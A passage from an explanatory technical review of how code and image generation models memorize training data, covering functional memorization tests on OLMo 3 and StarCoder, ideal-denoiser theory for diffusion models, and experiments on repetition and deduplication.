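`'Varna': [(500, 0.045), (1000, 0.075), (10000, 0.10), (float('inf'), 0.13)]`

A loop goes through the pairs and stops at the first threshold that the sales don't exceed. Sales of 800 in Varna earn 7.5 percent.

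Meeus and colleagues gave the 32-billion-weight version of OLMo 3 only the function's first line, which contains the name `calculate_commission_rate` and the names of the two inputs. Nothing in it points to Bulgaria. The model wrote a function for Sofia, Varna and Plovdiv, the same three cities. Its entry for Varna held the rates alone:

`'Varna': (0.045, 0.075, 0.10, 0.13)`

The thresholds of 500, 1,000 and 10,000 had moved into a chain of "if" statements, so sales of 800 in Varna still earned 7.5 percent. A version of the model saved before this stage of training wrote flat rates for New York, Los Angeles, Chicago and Houston when given the same line.

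Comparing the wording would have missed this copy. Researchers often make that comparison with BLEU, a score between 0 and 1 for how many short runs of tokens two passages share. Meeus and colleagues treat 0.75 or more as near-verbatim copying, and the two commission functions scored 0.26. Yet when run on the same ten inputs, they behaved the same way on eight. They handle errors differently. If the city is unknown, the original stops with an error, while the model's version returns a rate of zero.

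The researchers call this functional memorization, and they measure it by running the code:

functional similarity = inputs on which both functions behave the same ÷ all test inputs

They count a training function as functionally memorized if the model's version scores at least 0.8 on functional similarity and below 0.75 on BLEU, and the comparison model's version scores below 0.8 on functional similarity. The last condition is meant to exclude functions that a model could write without having trained on them.

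Functions taken from real projects are hard to run because they often need other files, a database or a web service. Meeus and colleagues therefore gave each function to an AI coding agent, Claude Code, which built stand-ins for whatever was missing. The agent designed ten inputs by reading the original function, then ran all three versions on them. It compared their return values, errors, printed text, saved files and requests to other services. The researchers discarded a result if fewer than eight inputs worked, if the inputs exercised less than 80 percent of the function's lines, or if every input produced the same outcome. About 90 percent of functions passed these checks in most of the tests. A simpler automated method, without an agent, got usable results for only 12.8 percent of the Python functions the researchers tried it on.

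### How common functional copying is

Meeus and colleagues tested OLMo 3 on five programming languages and tested two older models, StarCoder and CrystalCoder, on Python. They found functional memorization in 0.3 to 3.4 percent of the functions they selected. The rate was 1.0 to 3.4 percent for OLMo 3 32B, somewhat lower for the 7B version, and 0.5 percent or less for the two older models. By the same before-and-after comparison, the models had copied 0.3 to 1.0 percent of functions near-verbatim.

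These percentages apply to a selected set of functions, not to code in general. The researchers took functions of 10 to 50 lines and kept the 7 to 10 percent that a language model judged to reveal business rules or other internal logic the owner would want to protect. They selected these functions because a leak would matter most there.

The filter let through a lot of material that nobody would keep secret. Its instructions ruled out homework and programming puzzles, but several published examples closely match public exercises. One calculates a speeding fine with an allowance for the driver's birthday, and another is a password puzzle from Advent of Code, an annual programming contest. The commission function is probably an exercise too, because the researchers found three other functions in the training data that encode very similar rules in different code. These examples show that a model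 can retain specific rules while changing the code, but they are poor evidence that it leaks trade secrets, which would usually appear in far fewer places.

Text matching, which compares wording, and the execution test, which compares behaviour, mostly flagged different functions. For OLMo 3 32B, text matching missed 92.2 percent of the functions that the execution test flagged, and the execution test did not flag 66.9 percent of the functions that text matching did. Some of that 66.9 percent had copied only boilerplate, while others were obvious copies with one important change. In one case the model reproduced a function that fetches book ratings from Goodreads, with a BLEU score of 0.88, but put a variable name where the original had a secret key. Every request it sent therefore differed from the original's, and its functional similarity was zero.

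An agent needs two to five minutes to run each function, so Meeus and colleagues looked for a faster test. The best was to ask another language model whether two functions do the same thing. When set to wrongly flag 1 percent of the non-matching functions, this test caught 68 percent of the matching ones. But in the Python set where they measured this, only about 2 percent of the model's functions behaved like the originals. Among 10,000 such functions, the test would flag about 134 real matches and 98 false ones, so someone would still have to run the flagged code.

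### Copying or better programming

The comparison model is the weakest part of the design. A full counterfactual test like Zhang and colleagues' takes too much compute for models of this size, so Meeus and colleagues used earlier checkpoints for comparison, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. For StarCoder, they used the base model, which its developers had trained further on Python to make the final version.

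A checkpoint saved before the model trained on a function also lacks everything else the model learned afterwards. The earlier OLMo 3 32B checkpoint solved 37 percent of HumanEval, a standard set of small programming problems, and the later one solved 51 percent. The later checkpoint may therefore have got some functions right through better programming rather than memorization.

One published example shows the difficulty: a rate limiter, which stops a program from accepting too many requests at once. The original uses a standard method in which an allowance refills over time and each accepted request uses up one unit. The later model wrote this correctly, in different words. The earlier model tried the same method but got the logic backwards, so the researchers counted the function as memorized. But a better programmer could have written it correctly without having memorized it. Skill does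 not help with the commission function, because there is no way to work out what a salesperson in Varna earns. The individual examples with arbitrary numbers are therefore better evidence of memorization than the overall percentages.

Comparing against an earlier checkpoint can also undercount memorized functions. One of the two collections that supplied functions for OLMo 3 was also used in its earlier training. If the earlier checkpoint had already memorized a function, both versions would reproduce it, and the researchers would not count it. The earlier checkpoint reproduced the behaviour of up to 6.3 percent of the C functions. Some of those were probably easy to write and others memorized, but this comparison can't distinguish between them.

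### Repeated ideas

Yang and colleagues found that passages that occurred more often in CodeParrot's training data also appeared more often in its output. Meeus and colleagues later asked whether functional copying also depends on repetition, and if so, which kind. They counted two kinds of near-duplicate for each Python function. Textual near-duplicates share much of the function's wording. Semantic near-duplicates are worded differently, but a network that turns code into lists of numbers gives them lists very close to the original's, much as CLIP does with pictures of the same scene.

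| What OLMo 3 32B wrote | Textual near-duplicates (average) | Semantic near-duplicates (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Similar wording to the original | 4.8 | 55 |
| Same behaviour, different wording | 0.9 | 83 |
| Neither | 0.2 | 14 |

Copies in similar wording were associated with how often the training data repeated that wording, while functions that matched only in behaviour were associated with how many differently worded versions of the same idea it contained. This pattern held in all five languages when the researchers put both counts into one statistical model. It may explain why the wording changes. If the training data contains dozens of versions of a commission table, the rates stay the same but the code around them varies, so the code model is more likely to learn the rates than the surrounding code.

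This is a correlation, however, and the table groups functions by what the later model wrote, including functions that the earlier model also got right. A task that 83 other people have programmed is probably common, and a model should do well on common tasks whether or not it has memorized anyone's solution. Rate limiters presumably have many semantic near-duplicates because writing one is a common task.

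Copied code can also be a convention. StarCoder reproduced a function that turns a password into an encryption key, including its salt, an extra string mixed into the password. A salt should be random, but the original function used the fixed text `salt_`, and so did the model. Nobody would choose that string by reasoning about security. But if thousands of programmers had pasted it from the same tutorial, it would be a shared convention, like the MIT licence, rather than text specific to one file.

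Meeus and colleagues suggest removing semantic near-duplicates before training, as developers already do with repeated text. They did not test whether this reduces functional memorization, and it could make models worse at writing common code such as a rate limiter, since they also learn to write one from its many versions.

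## Theory: why the training objective rewards copying

For any finite set of training images, an exact formula gives the denoiser with the lowest possible training error, and a generator that followed this formula would produce only copies of those images.

### The best possible denoiser

The formula is simplest when the noise goes on top of an undimmed image, so that the noisy image is y = x + σ · ε and σ is the noise level. (Dividing the earlier blend by √a gives the same thing, and a = 0.25 corresponds to σ = 1.73.)

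Given y, the denoiser has to estimate the clean image behind it. The estimate with the lowest average squared error is the average of all the clean images that could have produced y, weighted by how probable each one is. During training, only the training images x₁ to x_N could have produced it. Large amounts of noise are less likely than small ones, so the training images nearest to y are the most probable sources. In *From Modes to Memories*, López Amado, Fumero and Locatello (2026) write the result as:

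best estimate = w₁ · x₁ + w₂ · x₂ + … + w_N · x_N

wᵢ is proportional to exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

Here ‖y − xᵢ‖² is the sum of the squared pixel differences, and the weights add up to 1. An image that occurs 100 times in the training set counts 100 times in the sum over training images.

Suppose the training set consists of two one-pixel images with values −1 and +1, and the noisy value is 0.2. The squared distances are 1.44 and 0.64, which give these estimates:

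| Noise level σ | Weight of −1 | Weight of +1 | Best estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| 0.2 | 0.00005 | 0.99995 | 0.9999 |

With a lot of noise, the best estimate is close to the average of the whole training set, which for photographs would be a blur. With little noise, the best estimate is almost exactly one training image.

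Generation runs from high noise to low, and each step moves the picture towards the current estimate. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, describe this as positive feedback. As the picture gets closer to one training image, that image's weight in the estimate rises, which pulls the picture closer still. The process always ends at a training image, and the starting noise determines which one. A diffusion model can therefore produce something new only if its network does not fully minimize the training loss.

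### Captions and code prefixes

For the ideal denoiser, a caption only changes how much each training image counts. López Amado and colleagues treat it as a second factor in the weights:

wᵢ is proportional to (probability of xᵢ given the caption) · exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

If a caption belongs to only one image, every other image gets a weight of zero, and the best estimate is that image at every noise level. In the example above, if the caption "dark" belongs only to −1, the best estimate is −1 even when the noisy value is 0.2 or 5. If a thousand photographs share the caption "sunset", the estimate starts as an average of all of them, and the starting noise still determines which one comes out.

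The same reasoning applies to code models. Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, shows that the training error is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each token follows a given prefix in the training set. Suppose a prefix occurs four times, followed by `return` three times and by `raise` once. The best probabilities are then 0.75 and 0.25. If a prefix occurs only once, the best prediction gives its next token a probability of 1. (A real model can get as close to 1 as its weights allow but never quite reach it.)

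Adding the predicted token to a unique prefix makes a longer prefix that is also unique, so the next token also gets a probability of 1, and so on to the end of the file. An ideal model given the opening lines of the sensor function would write out all eleven constants and the misspelled comment. If a prefix had a thousand different next tokens, each occurring once, the model would give each a probability of 0.001. Once it had picked one, only one file would still match, and the model would copy the rest of that file.

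In both kinds of model, the objective rewards copying when the input is specific enough to have only one answer in the training data. This fits StarCoder2's higher completion rate with longer prompts.

However, the formulas apply only to inputs that occur in the training data. If a user's prompt matches no training caption, or a programmer's file matches no training file, the training error doesn't determine the output, which depends instead on how the network generalizes from similar inputs. Even when given exact training captions, real models copy far less often than the ideal denoiser, which would return a training image every time. Carlini and colleagues found no copies for nearly all the captions they tried.

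### How a prompt leads to a finished copy

Kim, Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Diffusion Models Memorize*, analyse why a memorized caption can give a sharp picture after one denoising step, as Webster found, and how guidance affects the steps that follow. At the first step the input is pure noise. The estimate without the prompt is therefore close to the average training image, while the estimate with the prompt can already be the memorized image. At a guidance setting of 7.5, the combined estimate is roughly:

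average + 7.5 · (memorized image − average)

In the one-pixel example, the average is 0. If the prompt belongs to +1, the first combined estimate is 7.5, far past the training image, and this pushes the partly denoised picture strongly toward +1. The network uses that picture as input for both estimates at the next step, so the prompt now also affects the estimate that doesn't receive it. By the end both estimates can equal +1, and the combination is then 1 + 7.5 · (1 − 1) = 1, an exact copy of the training image.

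Kim and colleagues prove that a model with low enough training error on an image is likely to copy it at the first step. The error has to be very low because turning a noise estimate into an image estimate multiplies any mistake by √((1 − a)/a), which is about ten when a = 0.01.

They then measured these estimates in Stable Diffusion 1.4, using 446 of Webster's captions and their training images. Of these captions, 135 were memorized, meaning that at least one of 20 outputs had an SSCD score above 0.7 with the caption's training image. At the first step, the prompted estimates for memorized captions were already closer to the training image than those for the other 311. Over the next few steps they got even closer, while the typical distance for the other captions grew. The gap between the estimates with and without the prompt was also larger for memorized captions during most of the process,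 which helps explain why Hong and colleagues could use a large gap to search for memorized prompts.

This explains how a memorized image comes out of the model, but not why training produced such a low error on that image but not others. The proofs also assume ideal estimates, which real networks only approximate.

### Why most outputs are new

Real models can be far from the ideal denoiser. In *On Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2025) trained a model without captions on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs, and found no copies among 10,000 outputs. They counted an output as a copy if it was more than three times closer to one training image than to any other. One reason for the gap is that training normally stops long before the network reaches the optimum. Another is that the network's design may prevent it from ever getting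 there.

In a convolutional network, each output pixel depends only on a patch of nearby pixels, and the network applies the same rule everywhere in the image except near the edges. Kamb and Ganguli worked out the best denoiser that obeys both restrictions. It uses the same formula as before, but compares patches instead of whole images. Each pixel ends up matching the centre of the training patch that most resembles its surroundings. That patch can come from any position in any training image, so the result is a mosaic of pieces from many images.

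Their simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white. An unrestricted denoiser can generate only those two. The restricted denoiser can generate any black-and-white picture in which each pixel has the majority colour of the 3-by-3-pixel patch around it. The number of such pictures grows exponentially with image size.

To test the theory, they gave trained networks and their formula the same starting noise and compared the results. The formula needed no training, but they set its patch size at each noise level to match the networks. They measured agreement with r², which is 1 for a perfect match. Across four collections of small images, the median r² for their best-fitting version was between 0.89 and 0.96. The formula also predicted some of the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. In the last steps, each pixel depends on a patch only about five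 pixels wide, so a leg can form in one part of the picture without any information about how many there already are.

This is strong evidence for small convolutional networks without captions, but Stable Diffusion also uses attention, which lets distant parts of an image affect each other. On CIFAR-10, the patch formula still described a network with attention better than the ideal denoiser that copies whole images did (median r² of 0.77 versus 0.48), but it missed much of what made the objects coherent. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) extends the patch argument to diffusion models that generate tokens, and finds that the protection against copying weakens when the training set is small or the patches are large.

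Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, tested whether a network learns its particular training images or what faces have in common. They split celebrity photographs into two non-overlapping sets, trained a separate denoiser on each, and generated images from both, starting with the same noise.

| Images in each training set | What the two networks generated |
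|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Near-copies of their own training images |
| 1,000 | Faces similar to a training image, with distortions |
| 100,000 | Nearly the same new face from both networks |

The networks trained on 100,000 images had no training images in common, so they could not have produced the same face by copying. Limited storage may partly explain why they did not copy. Each network had 7.6 million weights, while 100 of these photographs contain 640,000 pixels and 100,000 contain 640 million.

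But limited space alone doesn't explain why both networks arrived at the same faces. Kadkhodaie and colleagues attribute this to a built-in tendency to keep smooth, wave-like patterns that follow the outlines in an image and remove the rest as noise. To test this, they trained a network on pictures of plain disks that differed only in position, size and brightness. It still kept extra wave-like patterns that the best possible denoiser would have removed. When they rearranged the pixels of every face in the same way, which destroyed the outlines, denoising got much worse. The tendency suits photographs, so a network can learn to denoise new ones well without storing its training images.

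These experiments compare typical outputs and could easily miss one copied photograph among 100,000. A network can also move towards its training images without copying them. *Beyond Sample Copying* (Kaiser and Kollmann, 2026) found that, at medium noise levels, diffusion models become better at denoising their training images than other images as training goes on. It also used a simplified two-dimensional model to show how the network's remaining errors can prevent exact copies.

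Code models have limited capacity too. *Next-token prediction capacity* (2024) proves that a model with k weights and a vocabulary of V tokens can match arbitrary next-token probabilities for at most k / (V − 1) different prefixes. For 15 billion weights and 50,000 tokens, that is about 300,000 prefixes, far fewer than a large training set contains. This limit doesn't apply to verbatim copying, which only requires the model to make one token very likely after each prefix, not to match all 50,000 probabilities.

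### Whether models need to memorize rare examples

Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that some memorization is necessary for the best accuracy. If so, better training could not remove all memorization without lowering accuracy. His argument is about classifiers, which assign labels to images. By his definition, which resembles that of Zhang and colleagues, a classifier has memorized an example's label if it would probably get that label wrong without training on the example.

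The argument depends on photographs having a long tail, with many kinds of picture that are individually rare but together make up a large share of the data. Suppose a training set of n images includes one bird photographed from directly below. That view may turn up about once in every n new images, in which case learning from the example will help, or it may never occur again. One example isn't enough to tell which. A classifier that ignores all such examples will fail on the useful ones, so the most accurate classifier also memorizes examples that never recur.

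Feldman's theorem puts a price on ignoring them:

expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ₁ · (expected number of one-off examples the model gets wrong)

The factor τ₁ is the average frequency of a type that appeared exactly once in the training set. Feldman works through a case with 50,000 types and 50,000 examples, in which the second most common type is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17 percent of the examples are then the only ones of their type. A classifier that doesn't fit these examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best possible rate of 15 percent.

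Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the idea by training 2,000 classifiers on random 70 percent subsets of ImageNet. For about 32 percent of the training images, training on the image raised the chance that a classifier labeled it correctly by at least 30 percentage points. Removing these images lowered accuracy on new images by about 3.4 points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by about 2.6. The memorized images were therefore slightly more useful than average.

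A classifier can memorize that a photograph shows a heron without being able to reproduce the photograph. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) studies a kind of memorization closer to the one that matters for generators. In one of its tasks, each example is a long string of zeros and ones, with certain positions fixed for each type of example and the rest random. A learner that sees several examples of a type can discard the positions that differ, but a learner that sees only one can't tell which positions are fixed, so an accurate model has to retain a lot of irrelevant detail. For a related task, predicting the next symbol in a sequence, the paper proves that any model close to the best accuracy must contain nearly all the information in a large share of its training examples.

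A code model trained on only one file from a laboratory is in a similar position, since the calibration constants might recur in the laboratory's other files or never matter again. But Brown and colleagues assume that different types of example are unrelated, which is much less true of real code. Their theorem also doesn't show that anyone could extract the information.

*Does Generation Require Memorization?* (Shah, Kalavasis et al., 2025) adapts Feldman's theorem to diffusion models and shows that the benefit of memorizing depends on the noise level. With little noise, rare kinds of image remain distinct, so the argument for memorizing them still applies. With a lot of noise, they blur into the common kinds, and there is much less to gain from memorizing them. Because the high-noise steps settle a picture's overall layout and the low-noise steps fill in fine detail, a model might need to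 memorize textures but not whole compositions.

They tested this by training the network on a single, fixed noisy version of each image at high noise levels and leaving the rest of training unchanged. With 1,000 training faces, the share of outputs they counted as exact copies fell from 34 to 7.5 percent and image quality improved slightly, so much of the ordinary model's copying was unnecessary. With 3,000 faces, less than half a percent of outputs were copies under either method. The change alone had little effect on Stable Diffusion with captions, where the average similarity to the nearest training image fell from 0.378 to 0.373.

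Feldman's argument about rare examples also doesn't fit most of the copies that researchers have extracted from image models. The Lotz portrait and the carpet seller's room were repeated many times in the training data. The argument fits Imagen's three unrepeated outliers better. Even where memorizing rare examples helps overall, each one contributes very little. In Feldman's example, failing to learn a single one-off image adds about one error per 106,000 predictions, so a model can be made to forget one photograph without becoming noticeably worse.

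The exact denoiser gives a different reason why unusual images might be memorized. When an image is far from all others, the others get little weight near it, so the denoiser can keep pulling nearby noisy pictures towards it at higher noise levels. López Amado and colleagues show that, for a rare image with a single neighbour, doubling the distance to that neighbour doubles the noise level at which this pull disappears.

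The researchers looked for the effect in trained networks by adding unusual pictures, including coloured handwritten digits, to 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. They then repeatedly denoised each added picture and checked whether it stayed the same. Digits added just once often changed less than similar digits the model had not trained on. But none of the pictures added four times or fewer appeared among 100,000 outputs. The denoising test starts with the picture itself, so it is closer to membership inference than to extraction. The results suggest that a network can retain a trace of a rare image but almost never generate it without a caption that singles it out.

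### What the theory can't predict

The exact denoiser would copy every captioned photograph it was trained on, so it can't explain why a model copied one and not another. The explanation has to come from how real networks differ from it, and there are several competing accounts. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, list limited capacity, the way training adjusts the weights, and the network's design, and conclude that how these interact remains unclear. They argue that researchers should study what a model learns before it starts to memorize, not only why it hasn't memorized yet.

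The theory also treats two captions as either the same or different, while a real text encoder gives similar captions similar vectors. The model's output for a caption that belongs to only one photograph may therefore still depend on thousands of other photographs with nearly the same caption. None of these results predicts how distinctive a caption must be, or how many copies of a photograph the training set must contain, before a network of a given size reproduces the photograph.

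## Training experiments on repeated items and deduplication

To measure the effect of repetition on its own, researchers add extra copies of chosen images to a training set and count how often the trained model reproduces them. López Amado and colleagues did this with 64 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. They repeated the images between 2 and 800 times, with eight images at each of eight repeat counts. They trained a model without captions and generated 50,000 pictures, of which 16,605 were copies of the 64 repeated images.

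The repeated images made up about 20 percent of the enlarged training set but 33 percent of the output. The ideal denoiser, which only outputs copies of training images, would return each image in proportion to its share, so the trained network overproduced the repeated ones. The outputs that weren't copies were close to normal. Their FID, a score for how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, was 4.7, compared with 3.9 for a model trained without the extra copies.

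For that comparison, the researchers used a model OpenAI had already released instead of training one alongside their own. The model with repeats had a 1 to 4.5 percent higher error on unseen images, so the two aren't perfectly matched, but a gap that small can't explain 16,605 copies.

### How many repeats it takes

López Amado and colleagues looked for the number of repeats at which a model starts to reproduce a training picture. In the experiment that added unusual pictures to 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, they included each picture 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 times. Copies began to appear at about eight repeats. Pictures added eight times each appeared between 1.3 and 13.6 times per 100,000 outputs, and every picture added 16 times or more appeared at least once.

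Copying did not rise in proportion to the number of repeats. The training set held 11,512 examples, so in 100,000 outputs the ideal denoiser would return an image about 9 times if it was added once and about 69 times if it was added eight times. The trained networks copied the added images much less often than this in both cases. López Amado and colleagues suggest that a network absorbs a typical image into what it has learned from similar images unless the image is repeated often.

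Eight repeats is not a safe limit for every model. In this experiment, eight copies made up 0.07 percent of the training set. The same share of Stable Diffusion's 160 million training images would be about 111,000 copies, yet Carlini and colleagues extracted images that had only a few hundred. Stable Diffusion was trained with captions, which probably make a repeated image much easier to extract.

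Somepalli's group tested repetition with captions by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 10,000 captioned web images and drawing some of them more often than others during training. Somepalli and colleagues scored each model by the SSCD score that its most copy-like 5 percent of outputs exceeded. On the web images, the score rose until the chosen images were ten times as likely to come up as the rest, and then fell. On a set of photographs from ten ImageNet categories, it went up with repetition throughout. (The effect was much weaker when each repeat had a different caption.)

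This score compares each output with its nearest match anywhere in the training set, so it can't show whether the model copied the repeated images or others. Measuring similarity to only one planted image can miss copying of other images. *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (2026), which plants repeated images when fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 on faces, warns that with few repeats it becomes unclear which training image the model has memorized.

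In *SolidMark*, Kriplani, Pham and colleagues (2025) developed a way to test whether a model has memorized individual images. They put a plain grey border of a random shade around each training image. After training, they gave the model an image and its caption and had it fill in the border. Nothing in the image indicates the right shade, so the model can only produce it reliably if it has memorized that image together with its border.

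One experiment fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 5,000 web images, some of which were repeated two to five times with a different border each time. An image counted as memorized if the shade the model produced matched any of that image's borders, so images with more repeats were also more likely to match by chance. The table compares the results with what random guessing would give if the shades were spread evenly from 0 to 1.

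| Copies of the image | Shade within 0.1 | By guessing | Shade within 0.005 | By guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 36% | 10% | 2% |
| 3 | 56% | 49% | 26% | 3% |
| 4 | 56% | 59% | 24% | 4% |
| 5 | 68% | 67% | 36% | 5% |

With the loose tolerance, guessing could explain most of the rise. The strict tolerance gives much better evidence, because the model matched a border for 36 percent of the images with five copies, about seven times the rate expected by chance. Even two copies had a measurable effect. But the model received the picture itself as a hint, so these figures don't measure how often it would reproduce the picture from a caption.

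### How firmly a network holds an image

Counting copies among a model's outputs misses images that the network has stored but almost never generates. López Amado and colleagues therefore run the clean image itself through the denoiser at a fixed noise level σ and feed the result back in, up to 50 times. The image hardly changes at low σ, but an ordinary image drifts into a blur at high σ. The critical scale is the largest σ at which the image stays close to the original, and a higher value means that the network has memorized the image more strongly.

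| Images | Typical critical scale |
|---|---|
| Not in the training set | 0.137 |
| In the training set once | 0.142 |
| Repeated 8 to 800 times | 1.04 to 1.43 |
| The 64 chosen images, in the model trained without extra copies | 0.12 to 0.27 |

The last row shows that repetition causes the high values, not anything special about the chosen images. Running the denoiser for 500 rounds instead of 50 made the difference clearer. The critical scale stayed the same for images repeated 800 times, but fell by a factor of 165 for images that appeared in the training set only once, which had been drifting slowly all along.

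Going from 8 copies to 800 raised the critical scale by a factor of only 1.38. The formula for the ideal denoiser explains why extra copies matter so little here. Suppose the training set contains two different images a distance d apart, and copies of the first make up a small share θ of the examples. When the denoiser receives the first image, the weights of the two images in its estimate are proportional to:

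first image: θ

second image: (1 − θ) · exp(−d² / 2σ²)

The estimate stays near the first image roughly as long as the first weight is larger. Raising σ increases the second weight, and the two are equal when θ ≈ exp(−d² / 2σ²). Solving for σ gives the critical scale:

critical scale ≈ d / √(2 · ln(1/θ))

If an image makes up one in a million training examples, its critical scale is about 0.190 · d. At two in a million it is 0.195 · d, an increase of less than 3 percent. Even a hundred times as many copies would raise it by only 22 percent. Doubling the distance to the other image doubles it. (The formula is accurate about these proportions but overstates the critical scale itself by 15 to 35 percent for shares between one in a million and one in a hundred.)

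Trained networks roughly follow the same pattern. Across the 288 pictures in the experiment with added images, doubling the number of copies multiplied the critical scale by about 1.5, and doubling the distance to other training images multiplied it by about 4. Copies probably have a stronger effect than the formula predicts because each extra copy also adds training steps on that image.

The number of copies affects how often an image appears in the output much more than it affects the image's critical scale. In the ideal denoiser, cutting an image from 100 copies to one makes it 100 times less likely to appear, but lowers its critical scale by only about 18 percent if the copies initially made up one in ten thousand training images. In a trained network, however, an ordinary CIFAR-10 image that occurred once had almost the same critical scale as one the network had never trained on. Deduplication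 can therefore have a larger effect in practice than the ideal formula suggests.

### What removing duplicates achieves

Carlini and colleagues tested deduplication on CIFAR-10, which contains many near-duplicate images. They removed 5,275 of the 50,000 images, trained a new model on the rest and searched about a million outputs for copies. The number of different training images they recovered fell 23 percent, from 1,280 to 986.

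The remaining 986 may include some false matches. Carlini and colleagues counted an output as a copy if it was unusually close to one training image compared with the next-closest training images. When Kriplani and colleagues applied this measure to 5,000 outputs from their own CIFAR-10 models, the top-ranked matches were mostly blurry pictures of nearly one colour. Deduplication wouldn't remove matches like these, so it may have prevented more than 23 percent of the real copies. The software also removed only pairs above a fixed similarity, which could have left looser near-duplicates in the data.

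Carlini and colleagues expected deduplication to have a larger effect on models trained on web images, where copying was more closely tied to repetition. The usual evidence is a comparison of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1. Somepalli and colleagues searched 8 million images from Stable Diffusion's source data and found about 50 groups of at least 250 near-identical pictures. They prompted both versions with 40 captions from each group. Version 1.4 copied pictures from some of the groups, while version 2.1, which was trained on deduplicated data, copied almost none.

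The developer, Stability AI, also replaced the text encoder between versions 1.4 and 2.1, which changed how the model represents every caption, including the padding that fills the space after a short one. A prompt that made version 1.4 reproduce a photograph might not work in 2.1 even if both models had trained on the same images. The comparison also covers only groups of images already known to be repeated, and ordinary users' prompts still produced some apparent copies from version 2.1.

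*Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* comes closer to a controlled test. The Stable Diffusion 3 developers trained models with the Stable Diffusion 2.1 design on two versions of their data. They removed only exact duplicates from one version, and also removed near-duplicates from the other, defined as images with an SSCD score above 0.5 against an image they kept. They then repeated Carlini and colleagues' search. Removing near-duplicates reduced the number of suspected copies by a factor of five.

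These are suspected copies because the developers counted pictures that kept recurring for the same caption, without matching them to training images. The count could also include pictures that shared a layout but differed in their details. The developers took the captions from the most repeated images, where deduplication has the most to remove. The result is good evidence that near-duplicates cause much of this kind of copying, but it doesn't show how much deduplication reduces copying for captions in general.

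OpenAI had reported an even larger effect for DALL·E 2, an image generator it released in 2022. According to Nichol's *DALL·E 2 Pre-Training Mitigations* (2022), the company generated pictures from 50,000 training captions with an early model and found a few hundred copies of training images. Almost all were simple graphics with many near-duplicates in the training data. Deduplication removed nearly a quarter of the training images, and when the company repeated the search on a model trained on the remaining images, it found no copies. Human judges slightly preferred the new model's pictures.

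Deduplication often removed images that were similar but not identical. Photographs of the same clock at different times of day might lead a model to memorize the clock, but they could also help it learn to draw clock hands. OpenAI had worried about losing such images, but the human judgments suggest that removing them did little harm. However, the search for copied images generated only one picture per caption, so it would usually miss an image that the model copied on one run in a hundred.

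No one appears to have compared how much the same code model copies when trained with and without duplicates. The closest experiments are on text. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022) found that models trained on standard web text copied more than 1 percent of their unprompted output word for word from the training data. One 61-word sentence occurred over 60,000 times in one training dataset. Models trained on deduplicated data produced memorized text about a tenth as often and needed fewer training steps to reach the same accuracy.

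Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) found in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* that a passage that occurred ten times in the training data appeared in the output about 1,000 times as often as one that occurred once. This resembles the threshold in the CIFAR-10 experiment, where a few extra copies took a picture from almost never appearing to appearing regularly. Deduplication can therefore help a lot even if it misses some copies.

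Deduplication would probably help code models too, since they also predict one token at a time and copy repeated passages more often than unrepeated ones. The size of the benefit is harder to estimate because programmers reuse code in ways that a search for repeated text doesn't always detect.

### How developers find near-duplicates

Developers usually look for duplicate images by comparing their embeddings, the lists of numbers that CLIP or SSCD produces for each image. To avoid comparing every pair, the Stable Diffusion 3 developers first sorted the images into 16,000 groups with similar embeddings and compared only images in the same group. If the groups are equal in size, this cuts the number of comparisons by a factor of 16,000. Within each group, a program keeps one image, removes every other image similar enough to it, and repeats this with the next remaining image.

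Two near-duplicates that end up in different groups are never compared, so OpenAI grouped its images several times in different ways. A pair separated in one grouping would probably be together in another. With five groupings, OpenAI found 97 percent of the duplicate pairs in a sample of its data.

The similarity threshold is harder to choose. Somepalli and colleagues used an SSCD score of 0.7 to find nearly identical images, while the Stable Diffusion 3 developers tested a cut-off of 0.5. A high threshold leaves cropped and edited copies in the data, but a low one removes different photographs of the same building or person. Neither setting handles templates such as the carpet seller's room well.

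For code, the simplest method computes a short fingerprint of each file and removes files with the same fingerprint. Adding one space changes the fingerprint, so developers also look for files that share many short runs of tokens. The usual measure is:

similarity = runs that occur in both files ÷ runs that occur in either file

Suppose a file has 200 tokens and therefore 196 runs of five tokens, all different. Someone copies the file and renames a variable that occurs ten times, in places far enough apart that no run contains it twice. Each occurrence changes five runs, so 50 of the 196 differ. The two files share 146 of the 246 distinct runs between them, which gives a similarity of 0.59. Deduplication with a similarity threshold of 0.7 would keep both files, although they are the same program.

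Meeus and colleagues describe a standard classification of copied code by how much has changed. It shows where such a search stops working:

| What differs between the two pieces of code | Does a search for shared runs find the copy? |
|---|---|
| Only spacing and comments | Yes, if the program ignores them |
| Names of variables and functions | Only if the names occur rarely |
| Some added, removed or altered statements | Depends on how many |
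| Everything except the behaviour | Usually not |

A search that compares whole files also misses code repeated within otherwise different files. If 200 projects contain the same 20-line function but their files differ elsewhere, no two of the files are near-duplicates, but the model still trains on the function 200 times. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem in text by also searching for long passages that recur anywhere in the data. That search still wouldn't detect the semantic near-duplicates that Meeus and colleagues linked to functional copying.

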